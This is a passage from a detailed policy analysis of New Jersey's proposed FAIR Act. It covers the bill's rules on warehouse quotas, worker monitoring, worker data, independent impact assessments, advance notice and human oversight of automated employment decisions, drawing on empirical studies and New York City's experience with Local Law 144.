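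California's warehouse quota law, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse operators to describe each quota in writing and forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate a warehouse operator whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, even without a complaint. These laws apply only to warehouses, while the FAIR Act would also cover offices, hospitals and shops.

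In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine and said it had no fixed quotas, because it judges each worker over a long period and against the rest of the site. The commissioner's office regarded this comparison as the kind of hidden quota the law was meant to prevent.

New Jersey would face the same dispute. Suppose a warehouse with 200 pickers warns the slowest ten each week. Pickers have no fixed number to reach, but each must stay ahead of ten others. If everyone speeds up by 10%, ten people still get warnings, and the pace needed to avoid one is higher. Brodner's account of A-4981 mentions undisclosed "quotas or performance standards," and the second term would cover a ranking. Disclosing the ranking rule would do limited good, since pickers still couldn't know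 at the start of the week how fast they must work to avoid a warning. A worker might do better to challenge the ranking under section 2(h) as a quota that keeps rising until people get hurt.

Disclosure could also help workers who are already injured. Gelman notes that the notices and impact assessments would leave a written record of the work the software required, which a worker with a repetitive strain injury could use to prove that the job caused the injury. At present, the employer often holds the only evidence of how fast the employee had to work.

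### Evidence on warehouse pace and injury

Most of the evidence concerns Amazon. *The Injury Machine* (2022), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, uses the company's own reports to federal regulators. It counts 6.8 serious injuries (those that lead to time off or lighter duties) per 100 workers at Amazon's US warehouses in 2021, against 3.3 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon said that it had hired tens of thousands of people to meet demand during the pandemic, and it has attributed its high rates in the past to unusually careful reporting. Both could explain part of the gap; new workers, for instance, get hurt more often. The comparison also can't separate the effect of work pace from that of other differences between Amazon and its competitors, such as the goods they handle.

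Gutelius and Pinto (2023), at the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for *Pain Points*. Of these, 41% said they had been injured while working at Amazon, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Amazon dismissed the study as a survey conducted on social media. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, because people in pain may be more willing to answer a survey about pain.

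Company documents are better evidence about causes. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff obtained internal Amazon documents for *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the report of an 18-month Senate inquiry. In one project, called Soteria, a team found a connection between speed and injuries. In another, called Elderwand, a team estimated that a picker at a robotic warehouse should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to limit the risk of back injury. Sanders's staff concluded that Amazon rejected changes because it feared they would reduce productivity. Amazon called the report wrong and outdated, said that a second team had reviewed Soteria's analysis and found no causal link, and pointed out that its recorded injury rate had fallen 28% since 2019.

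Regulators have had mixed results trying to prove the connection. Washington State's safety agency cited three Amazon warehouses for a hazardous pace of work, but in 2024 a judge at the state's industrial appeals board threw out the citations, finding that the agency had not proved its case. That December, Amazon settled federal ergonomics cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to adopt safety measures across the company. A New Jersey worker relying on section 2(h) would face the same difficulty as Washington's agency and have far less money for expert witnesses.

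*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compares Amazon warehouses with and without robots, which avoids some of the problems of comparing Amazon with its rivals. Severe injuries were about 40% less common in the warehouses with robots, where machines do more of the walking and heavy carrying, but less severe injuries were 77% more common. The most likely explanation is that robots bring shelves to the pickers, who then repeat the same movements faster and for longer. If so, the harm comes from what managers ask of workers after installing the robots, and a rule on quotas addresses that more directly than a rule on robots would.

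Taken together, this is good evidence that a fast, repetitive pace injures people, but weaker evidence about what pace is too fast in a particular building. Applying Section 2(h) requires determining the latter. The state labor department could make the section much more useful by publishing numerical limits for common tasks, as ergonomists already do for lifting.

### What "solely" leaves open

A union witness told the Assembly committee on November 16 about "time-off task metrics that measure every minute," Brodner reports. In a warehouse, time off task is usually time when a worker's scanner records nothing. According to internal Amazon documents that Vice described in 2022, managers at a Staten Island warehouse could dismiss someone who accumulated 30 minutes of it on three days within a year, or two hours in a single day. Amazon had said in 2021 that it would average the figure over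 a longer period, and that the measure's main purpose was to find faulty equipment.

A-4981 has a separate rule for such data. According to Brodner, employers could not take adverse action "solely" on the basis of continuous time-tracking tools, such as keystroke loggers and idle-time trackers. The pending Massachusetts bill with the same initials uses the phrase "continuous incremental time-tracking tools," which would also describe a scanner that records the time between items.

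Activity trackers are hard to trust because they record activity on a device, and many people work away from their devices. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that UnitedHealth's software had marked social workers as idle while they were counseling patients in drug treatment centers, because they weren't typing. Even a fairly accurate tracker makes many mistakes when few people are shirking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 remote workers are shirking, and the software flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 40 shirkers and 95 people who are doing their jobs, so fewer than a third of the flags will be right.

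A second source of evidence would correct most of those errors, and the word "solely" in effect requires one but sets no minimum standard for it. An employer could add a single late report or a manager's remark about attitude, and the decision would no longer rest solely on the log. Combining a keystroke logger with an idle-time tracker shouldn't be enough, since both are time-tracking tools. Asking the worker to explain the gap should be enough if the manager checks the answer, but that conversation is hard to distinguish from one in which the manager has already decided.

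The general rule against decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs is stricter, because it also covers decisions in which the output was the main factor. But a simple count of idle minutes may not be an AI output, in which case the weaker rule would be the worker's only protection against this cruder technology. Using "solely or determinatively" in both rules would remove the difference.

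The rule could also protect employees who fake their work. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees whom it accused of simulating keyboard activity. Keystroke data may be the only proof an employer has of such cheating. An employer in New Jersey would need other evidence, such as a lack of finished work, before it could act. That burden seems tolerable, since an employee who fakes activity all day should have finished little.

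### Monitoring, stress and the employers' case

Electronic monitoring doesn't seem to make people work better on average, so these limits may take little of value from employers. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with about 23,500 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did increase stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached nearly the same result from 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, effectively zero, and 0.11 with stress.

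A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, about 55% of the monitored workers would have above-median stress, compared with 45% of the others. Many of the underlying studies were short laboratory tasks or one-time surveys, which can't measure the effect of years of monitoring. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive. This supports the bill's notice requirement and its protection of homes and personal devices, though it doesn't show that these workers avoid the added stress.

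Some uses of monitoring can work well even if its average effect is zero, and the best evidence for employers concerns theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) compared 392 restaurants before and after they installed software that flags suspicious transactions. Detected theft fell by about a fifth. Revenue rose by roughly 7%, far more than the thefts were worth, apparently because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. The software monitored transactions on the restaurants' own systems during working hours, which the FAIR Act would permit after an assessment and notice.

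Safety is a stronger moral argument for monitoring, but the results vary more. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) put event-triggered cameras in trucks at two companies and had managers coach drivers using the footage. Risky incidents per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other (*Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors in Commercial Vehicle Operations*). Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* that after the federal government required electronic logs in trucks, drivers obeyed the limits on hours more often but had no fewer accidents, and unsafe driving such as speeding increased. Drivers who could no longer work past the limits apparently drove faster because they still had the same deliveries to make, so the finding is a warning about quotas as much as about monitoring.

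The effect can also wear off. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Staats and colleagues followed more than 5,000 hospital caregivers whose badges recorded whether they washed their hands. Compliance rose sharply at first, then declined, and fell below its original level when hospitals stopped the monitoring. People may come to wash their hands because they are monitored and lose the habit of doing it to protect patients.

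Some safety tools collect far more intimate data. Gelman (2026), in *Your Brain Clocks In*, cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany's report that more than 5,000 companies in mining, trucking and other industries were using SmartCap headwear, which reads electrical signals from the brain to detect fatigue. The purpose is good, because a haul-truck driver who falls asleep can kill people. But the number of customers doesn't show that the headwear prevents crashes, and a record of a driver's alertness could later be used in a dispute over an injury claim. California's legislature voted in August 2026 to restrict tools that collect neural data, and LCW's *A Concerted Effort to Regulate Workplace Technology*, a note to public employers, warned that such a bill could put security and productivity tools in doubt. The FAIR Act's bans, in contrast, would not stop employers from using fatigue headwear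 during a shift.

The remaining argument for monitoring is that it makes pay more accurate. Federal law requires employers to record the hours of most hourly workers, and a digital clock is usually more reliable than a paper timesheet filled in at the end of the week. But the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how timekeeping and monitoring data pass into payroll software, where rules configured by the employer can edit the recorded time, deduct pay automatically or decide who qualifies for a bonus. For example, software might deduct half an hour for lunch from a nurse who worked through it. If she works five such shifts a week, she loses two and a half hours' pay, and her payslip shows no sign of the error. Monitoring makes pay more accurate only if someone can trace how the recorded hours were turned into pay, so the Federation recommends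 that regulators require a record of every edit.

Most of the monitoring supported by good evidence happens at work, on the employer's property and for a narrow purpose, so the bans would hardly affect it. Employers would lose more from the assessment requirement, which applies to theft detectors as well as keystroke loggers.

### Rules on worker data

According to Gelman's summary, section 5 of the bill restricts selling or sharing worker data, requires notice of a breach within 48 hours, and makes employers and vendors "jointly and severally liable" for the resulting losses.

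How much this covers depends on what counts as worker data. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7767* (2026) includes personnel files, speed of work, performance against a quota, time spent on and off tasks, and keystroke records. A definition that broad would cover a warehouse picker's scan history, while one limited to names and account numbers would leave out most of what monitoring collects.

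The restriction on sharing has to let employers send data to the outside companies whose software usually runs payroll, scheduling and benefits. Later transfers are more troubling. The Federation of American Scientists describes verification services, analytics firms and data brokers that collect information about workers and give it back to employers as scores or warnings about reliability. A slow month at one warehouse could then count against a picker at another. Some sharing helps workers, as when a lender confirms a salary before approving a mortgage, so the rule would work best if it let workers authorize particular transfers and barred the rest.

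Selling worker data is easier to ban outright. According to Gander Newsroom's *Lansing area lawmakers joins with labor unions in proposing guardrails on AI* (2026), a Michigan bill would ban the sale of employees' and applicants' data and stop employers from keeping monitoring records for more than three years. Deleting records protects privacy because deleted records can't be stolen, but it can also hurt workers. Repetitive strain may take many years to become disabling, and under New Jersey's compensation law the two-year period for an occupational claim starts only when the worker knows of the disability and its connection to the job. By then, an employer following a three-year limit could have deleted the records of the work pace that caused the injury. Giving workers a copy of their records before deletion would address both concerns.

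The 48-hour deadline is much stricter than New Jersey's existing breach law, which requires companies to notify customers without unreasonable delay but sets no fixed deadline. European companies have 72 hours to tell a regulator. Fast notice matters when a thief has bank details, because a worker can close an account or freeze credit. But two days is often too short to work out whose records were taken. Companies would routinely miss a deadline that ran from the break-in, since many don't discover a breach for months. The deadline would be achievable if it ran from discovery and companies could send a brief first notice with details to follow.

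Data collected through workplace monitoring can be exposed. In April 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that WorkComposer, whose software takes screenshots of employees' screens, had left more than 21 million of these images open to anyone on the internet. The employees had no part in choosing the vendor, and such images can contain passwords, medical messages and customers' files.

Joint and several liability means that an injured person can collect the whole loss from any of the responsible parties. If thieves broke into a payroll vendor's system and took $400 from each of 500 workers, and the vendor then went bankrupt, the workers could recover the full $200,000 from their employer, which would have to seek the vendor's share itself. Employers, unlike workers, choose the vendor and decide how much data to collect. They will object that they can't inspect a software company's security,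 and for small businesses that is largely true. The rule would still give employers a financial reason to collect less data, and it would probably lead vendors to carry insurance because careful customers would ask for it.

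## Independent impact assessments and advance notice

Section 3 requires an independent impact assessment before an employer deploys a decision system or monitoring tool, and section 6 requires 60 days' written notice to workers and their union. These duties would apply even to software that breaks none of the bill's bans. Gelman and Brodner outline the duties but do not specify the criteria for independence, what the report and notice must contain, or how often an employer must repeat the assessment. Similar bills and New York City's law on hiring software are the best guide to what New Jersey might adopt on those points.

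### What section 3 requires

Employers must assess a tool before deploying it, but they could buy the software, install it and train managers on it first, as long as nobody used it on workers. This rule is clear for new products but less clear for software already in use when the act takes effect. An employer cannot assess a tool before deploying it if it deployed the tool years ago, so a court might read section 3 as exempting old systems. Employers would then have 18 months after enactment to deploy any tool without an assessment. A fixed deadline for assessing existing tools would prevent this.

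Updates cause a similar problem. Vendors often change the model behind a product several times a year without asking their customers. If every update counted as a new deployment, employers would be assessing constantly, but if none did, the product in use could soon differ from the one the assessor examined. The employer's purpose can change too. A warehouse might buy software that scores workers' pace to decide who needs coaching, then a year later use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The software would be the same, but the risk to workers would be much greater, which is a good reason to require a new assessment.

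Related laws and bills mostly handle changes in a tool by requiring yearly audits. DLA Piper's *New Jersey AI bias and non-disparagement laws would impose new requirements* (2023) explains that New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use a hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The New Jersey Legislature's 2024 committee substitute for A-3854 also called for yearly audits. An annual assessment would catch most gradual changes in a pace-scoring tool, though it could miss a bad update for months.

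Independence rules usually exclude people with an obvious conflict of interest. New York City's rules exclude anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. New York State's S. 7623-B uses a vaguer standard, "objective and impartial judgment." The city's rules still let an employer choose and pay its auditor, which is a more common source of pressure than the conflicts they exclude.

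Judging by the FAIR Act's bans, an assessor of a pace-scoring tool would need to find out whether it infers protected characteristics or union membership, whether it keeps recording during breaks, and whether the pace it rewards is likely to injure people. Under a more demanding bill published by the New York State Senate, the assessor must describe discrimination that could arise after the tool is in use and suggest ways to reduce it. For any disparate impact, the assessor must also judge whether the feature responsible is the "least discriminatory method" of measuring performance. This requires comparing the tool with alternatives, such as a score that adjusts for heavy items.

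Finally, the report goes into a public registry kept by the New Jersey labor department. The New York bill lets employers file either the whole assessment or an accessible summary. The choice matters because outside experts can't check the reasoning if a summary gives only the conclusion.

### What section 6 requires

The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, argues that workers and job candidates there have little power to learn how evaluation software affects them or to challenge the results. The New Jersey campaign, FAIR Act NJ, presents the bill's "transparency audits" as part of a right to know.

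Sixty days' notice is long compared with similar rules. New York City requires ten business days' notice to candidates, and New Jersey's vehicle-tracking law sets no waiting period. It is closer to the notice required for mass layoffs, which is 60 days under federal law and 90 under New Jersey law.

At a minimum, section 6(d)'s rule on undisclosed quotas would require the notice to state any productivity quota. To be useful, the notice would also have to name the tool, list the data it collects and the decisions it affects, and explain how to appeal. A picker told only that the company "may use automated tools to support operations" could not know whether stopping to help a colleague lowers their score.

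The 60 days' notice is most useful to unions. Federal labor law requires most private employers with unionized workers to bargain over important changes in working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that this includes hidden workplace cameras. A union can bargain only if it learns of a change in time, and two months is enough to hire an expert and propose limits. Only about one in six New Jersey workers belongs to a union. The others would receive the same notice but would have nobody to study it or negotiate for them.

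The notice requirement is hardest to apply to new employees. Warehouses hire thousands of people for the weeks before Christmas, and many of those jobs last less than 60 days. If each worker had to receive 60 days' notice, an employer could not use its ordinary scanners on seasonal staff. The sensible reading is that the waiting period applies when a system is introduced, and that anyone hired later receives the notice on or before the first day. Legislators should also allow for emergencies, since a hospital can't wait two months to replace its digital time clocks if their supplier suddenly goes out of business.

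### A warehouse buys pace-scoring software

Suppose the act is in force and a unionized warehouse with 300 employees, 240 of them pickers, wants software that turns scanner records into a weekly pace score. The contract the company signs on March 1 should give the assessor access to the vendor's technical documents, because without them the assessor may have little to review beyond marketing materials.

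On March 15 the company hires an assessor, who works for eight weeks. The assessor can't test the software by switching it on, because that might count as deploying it. Instead, the assessor runs the warehouse's scanner records from the past six months through the software to see what scores the pickers would have received. Suppose the assessor finds that the software counts waiting at a jammed conveyor as idle time. The vendor corrects the error, and the assessor runs the test again. The assessor also uses the federal lifting formula to check whether pickers could reach a good score safely.

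The assessor delivers the report on May 10, and the company files it in the state registry. On May 14 the company gives written notice to all 300 workers and the union. It can then start using the scores on July 13 at the earliest, about four and a half months after it signed the contract. Before that date it has to train the people who will review the scores.

The company could save two months by sending the notice on March 15, while the assessor is starting work. The 60 days would then end on May 14. The assessor would finish on May 10, so the union would have only four days to read the report before managers started using the scores. Neither Gelman nor Brodner describes a rule against this. If legislators want the assessment to inform workers, they should require the employer to file the report first and link to it in the notice.

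### Can an assessor find harm before it happens?

The argument for assessments has three premises: it is possible to detect harms before anyone uses the software, the assessor is skilled and independent enough to find and report them, and someone acts on the findings. If any of these is false, employers would pay for reports that don't protect anyone.

The first premise holds for some harms. An assessor can read a product's settings to learn whether it records workers during breaks, and can calculate the strain of lifting a given weight a given number of times. Old records can also reveal discrimination. Suppose the test on the warehouse's records flags as slow 8 of the 40 pickers over 55 (20%) and 16 of the 200 younger pickers (8%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time, so the assessor should investigate.

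Even here, the choice of measure could hide the problem. Bias audits usually compare the rates at which groups get the good result, which in this case is not being flagged. That rate is 80% for older pickers and 92% for younger ones, so the impact ratio is 0.80/0.92, or 0.87. This passes the four-fifths test even though the software flags older pickers two and a half times as often. Local Law 144 would also miss the disparity because its audits cover race and sex but not age, and because it applies to hiring and promotion but not discipline.

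Other harms depend on where people use the software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model came from Epic, a maker of medical records systems. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the model scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. An assessor who relied on Epic's figures would have approved the model, so assessors in New Jersey should test a system on the employer's own data where possible.

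Pooled data can mislead in the same way. LexisNexis' *AI's impact on workplace remains focus for state legislators* describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. Nearly 26% of the applications from Black candidates, and 15% of those from Asian candidates, were for positions where the hiring algorithm put their group at a disadvantage under the usual legal standard. An average across all the employers could look acceptable even if the tool did harm in particular jobs. The Stanford researchers had records of how the algorithm treated real applicants, but an assessor examining a new product often has nothing comparable. This is a strong argument for a second assessment after six months or a year of use.

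Some harms can't be measured in advance. An assessor can't tell from old scanner records whether pickers will skip breaks to protect their scores, because nobody was scoring them then. A first assessment can at most identify this risk and list what the employer should monitor, such as injury reports and missed breaks.

### Assessors chosen by the companies they assess

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different system at a random half of 473 plants. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. Under the old system,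 auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when their emissions were above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such a false report, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. Workplace software is also harder to measure than smoke, which probably makes the problem worse, because an assessor who wants to please a client has more room for judgment and less chance of being caught. Gelman's outline of section 3 includes nothing to prevent an employer from choosing the most lenient assessor. The state labor department could borrow from Gujarat by keeping a list of qualified assessors, assigning them at random and rechecking a sample of their reports. Employers would still pay for the assessments, but through a fee to the state.

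Even an honest assessor may not know what to look for. Judging a pace-scoring tool takes knowledge of statistics, ergonomics and employment law, and few people have all three. Assessors also need information that others control. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with or studied New York City's audits and found that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from vendors and employers. The FAIR Act could help by requiring vendors to cooperate.

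### What happened under Local Law 144

New York City provides the only substantial record of what employers do when a law requires audits of this kind. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool must have it audited each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but employers don't have to provide one.

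For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided their software fell outside the city's narrow definition of a covered tool. Regulators and applicants cannot tell from a company's website whether it has no covered tool or has ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," and it is perhaps the law's most serious defect.

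Nearly all of the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Withholding a bad result could be less expensive than publishing it. The city's fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in an expensive discrimination lawsuit. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if the city finds the violation.

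New York City rarely found violations of Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, but the state's auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and three-quarters of their test calls never reached the right department.

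The shortage of complaints was predictable because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. The city department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. In October 2026, the City Council held a hearing on a much broader proposal, Introduction 2602, which would require third-party validation before companies could market, sell or deploy AI systems.

The New Jersey bill avoids several of these weaknesses. It covers discipline, scheduling and dismissal as well as hiring, and an employer couldn't avoid it just by saying a manager made the final decision. A single registry is easier to search than hundreds of company websites. Most importantly, the notice goes to current employees and their union. A shop steward who receives a notice about new software can look for the matching report in the registry and complain if it isn't there, which no job applicant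 in New York could easily do.

But the bill, like New York's law, lets employers decide whether their software is covered. A company that decides its scheduling program isn't covered will send no notice and file no report, and no one checking the registry could tell it apart from a company that uses no such software. Requiring every larger employer to declare each year whether it uses covered systems, and to name them, would largely solve this, because a false declaration is much easier to prove than a mistaken reading of a definition. The registry also needs staff to read the filings. New York's experience suggests that an agency without such staff will miss most violations.

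### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a bad audit but not to act on it. A company could post an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws. New Jersey's 2024 substitute for A-3854 would have required employers to carry out the auditor's recommendations. Gelman and Brodner mention no such duty when they describe the FAIR Act.

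The bill's other provisions partly make up for this. If an assessor reports that a quota is likely to injure pickers, section 2(h) already forbids the quota, and the employer will have trouble claiming that it didn't know of the risk. The assessment could therefore be evidence of a violation, whereas an audit in New York mostly just provides information.

That also gives employers a stronger reason to avoid bad reports. Fox Rothschild's *New Jersey considers restricting use of artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, advice from an employers' law firm on the 2024 bills, discusses using attorney-client privilege to keep audits confidential. An employer could have its lawyers commission a private assessment and use the findings to fix the software before the official one, which would be good for workers. But it could also commission several assessments and file only the most favorable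 one.

Medicine had the same problem when drug companies published only their successful trials. The remedy was to register each trial before it began. New Jersey could require an employer to record an assessor's name in the registry when it hires the assessor, so that people would notice a missing report. Requiring employers to explain in the registry why they rejected a recommendation would also help. They wouldn't have to follow every recommendation, since assessors make mistakes.

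### Cost, delay, trade secrets and the supply of assessors

Business groups object most often to the burden on smaller firms. SHRM told a New York State Senate committee that the auditing requirements in a proposed New York AI law could be difficult for small and midsize businesses and suggested a narrower definition of high-risk AI.

Public estimates of what a New Jersey assessment would cost are hard to find. The closest official figure is from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which estimated that verifying a high-risk system would cost its supplier €3,000 to €7,500. That is €10 to €25 per worker at a company with 300 employees and €100 to €250 at one with 30. An assessor who has to analyze an employer's records and visit the site would probably charge more. At $200 an hour, 150 hours of work would cost $30,000, or $100 per worker at the larger company and $1,000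 at the smaller one. If a small employer had to pay that every year for each tool, the assessments could easily cost more than the software.

Sharing would reduce the cost. Suppose the vendor paid $30,000 for a general assessment of its product and divided the cost among 100 customers, and each customer paid $5,000 for a short check of its own settings and data. The cost to the 30-person firm would fall from $30,000 to $5,300. The general assessment could examine the model's design and training data, and the local check could look for the kind of failure that Michigan's hospitals found. In some cases, New York City already allows employers to rely on audits that use other companies' data, but without a local check these audits can hide problems at a single employer.

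Tomkowitz, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about New York City's Introduction 2602, objects that mandatory outside validation "could function as a pre-deployment approval system" and block useful technology. The criticism applies less well to section 3, which, as Gelman describes it, requires the employer to obtain and file a report but doesn't require an official to approve it. Still, the warehouse in the example waits more than four months, and if the new software would have prevented injuries, the delay harms workers too. An exception for safety tools that don't score or discipline anyone would address the clearest cases.

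The Chamber would prefer that companies assess and document their own high-risk tools. This would be faster and much cheaper, and some firms would do it well. But the assessments would no longer be independent at all, and Gujarat's auditors were inaccurate even though they were nominally independent. Self-assessment seems reasonable for low-risk software, such as a program that predicts how many cashiers a store needs, but it seems a poor substitute for independent assessment where a score can lose someone a job.

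Industry groups also complain that assessors have no settled standards to apply. CCIA's *Written Comments NJ A. 3854 A.3855 A.4030* (2024) pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was still developing the AI testing practices that the state's proposed impact assessments would need. Tomkowitz similarly argues that standards should come before enforcement. The objection is somewhat weaker now that the International Organization for Standardization has published guidance on AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in 2025. The guidance describes how to conduct an assessment but doesn't set limits on bias or physical strain, so two competent assessors could still disagree about the same warehouse. The labor department could use the 18 months before the act takes effect to set minimum requirements for common types of software.

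Trade secrets are a weaker objection to assessment than to publication. An assessor can sign a confidentiality agreement, but anyone can read a public registry, including the vendor's competitors. Vendors have a fair claim to protect their code and a model's exact weights, but a much weaker claim to hide what data a tool collects, what it scores and how often it makes mistakes, because workers need those facts to challenge a decision. The state could keep the full report and publish a version without the technical secrets, as long as the department, not the vendor, decided what to remove. Workers who understand a score will sometimes manipulate it, as some employers will object. But if a picker can raise a pace score by choosing the lightest items first, the score is a poor measure of work, and the assessor should report that.

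The supply of assessors may be the hardest constraint at first. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists 438 individuals and 189 organizations involved in algorithmic auditing, though some only did related work. New Jersey has roughly 200,000 private employers. If 1% of them needed one assessment in the first year, they would need 2,000 in total, more than ten for every organization on the list. The field has grown since 2022, and a legal requirement would attract more firms, as New York's did. But a rush of new business also attracts assessors who will approve anything quickly. Starting with employers of more than 500 people, and with tools that affect discipline or dismissal, would give the state time to find out which assessors do good work before the requirement applied to smaller firms.

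## Human oversight and the right to appeal

The FAIR Act relies on people to catch errors such as software mixing up two workers with the same surname. An assessor, who examines a system as a whole and usually before anyone uses it, can't foresee such errors. Section 9 requires human oversight of employment decisions, and section 8 lets workers see the data behind an adverse decision and appeal to a human reviewer. The campaign site, FAIR Act NJ, says oversight is meant to make people "responsible for hiring and firing decisions."

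### What "determinatively" rules out

Employers can give software more or less control over a decision. The software may decide alone, as when a delivery app closes a courier's account and sends an automatic email. A manager may approve the software's output, for instance by clicking "confirm" under a list of names. Or the manager may decide, using the output as evidence along with a supervisor's notes and a conversation with the worker.

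Section 9 forbids decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs. "Exclusively" covers decisions emailed automatically without human review. A federal proposal, the No Robot Bosses Act of 2025, uses only that word in its ban, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Bonamici, although it would also require independent human oversight. An employer could avoid a ban on exclusive reliance by having a manager click to approve each decision. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, so "determinatively" should at least cover decisions in which a manager approves whatever the AI recommends.

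The word's meaning is less clear for a manager who does weigh the evidence. New Jersey courts already use a similar term in discrimination cases. Under *Bergen Commercial Bank v. Sisler*, a 1999 state Supreme Court decision, a worker has to show that a protected trait had a "determinative influence" on the outcome. Roughly, the trait must have made a difference, but it need not have been the only or even the main reason.

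Suppose a manager choosing between two candidates for promotion gives up to 70 points for an interview and up to 30 for a software rating. Ana gets 60 and 10, for a total of 70. Ben gets 50 and 25, for a total of 75, and wins. The interview carried more than twice the weight of the software, but without the software Ana would have won. If "determinatively" means what it does in *Sisler*, Ben's promotion is illegal.

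The sponsors can't want this reading, because an output that never makes a difference is useless. The bill would come close to banning the software, and requiring assessments of it would make little sense. A court would more likely ask whether the output was the main factor, or whether the manager reached an independent conclusion. Ben's promotion would pass both tests. Still, an employer would have to guess which test applied, and legislators could easily prevent this by adding a definition to the bill. California's Senate Bill 947 offers one possible model. Under that bill, an employer that "primarily relies" on an output to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person investigate independently, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

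### Two hundred dismissals in an afternoon

Suppose a retailer's software recommends 200 dismissals and a manager approves them all in four hours, an average of 72 seconds each. That is enough time to read a summary, but not to check a roster or call a supervisor. A 15-minute conversation with each worker would take 50 hours.

If the law banned "exclusively" automated decisions, the retailer could answer that a person with full authority made each one. If the word were "determinatively," what the manager did in those 72 seconds would matter. If the 200 were seasonal workers who hadn't come in for three weeks, and she checked the attendance record each time, her review was quick but real. If the software had rated their attitude toward customers, she could have done little more than accept the ratings.

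Her record of approvals is evidence too. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong and a careful reviewer would notice half of the errors. That reviewer would reject about five of the 200, and the chance of rejecting none is less than 1%. Approving all 200 therefore suggests that the software is nearly perfect or that nobody is checking it. A court could more easily determine which is true if employers had to log what each reviewer opened and for how long.

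Approval at this speed does happen. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the insurer's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care. The doctors were qualified and had authority to disagree, which is much of what section 9 requires of a reviewer.

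### Applicants whom no person sees

A résumé filter raises a different problem. If 1,000 people apply for a job and the software passes 50 to a recruiter, the recruiter may read those 50 carefully, but no person looks at the other 950. The natural reading is that section 9 forbids this arrangement, even without the word "determinatively," because the software alone rejected those 950 applicants. The employer could still argue that it made only one decision, whom to hire, and that a human made it.

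Reading all 950 résumés for two minutes each would take about 32 hours, which would remove most of the reason for the filter. The recruiter could read a random sample of 100 instead. If 5% of the rejected applicants (about 48 people) were well qualified, the sample would contain about five of them, and the recruiter would almost certainly learn that the filter was making mistakes. But the other 43 would still be rejected unless the employer fixed the filter and ran it again.

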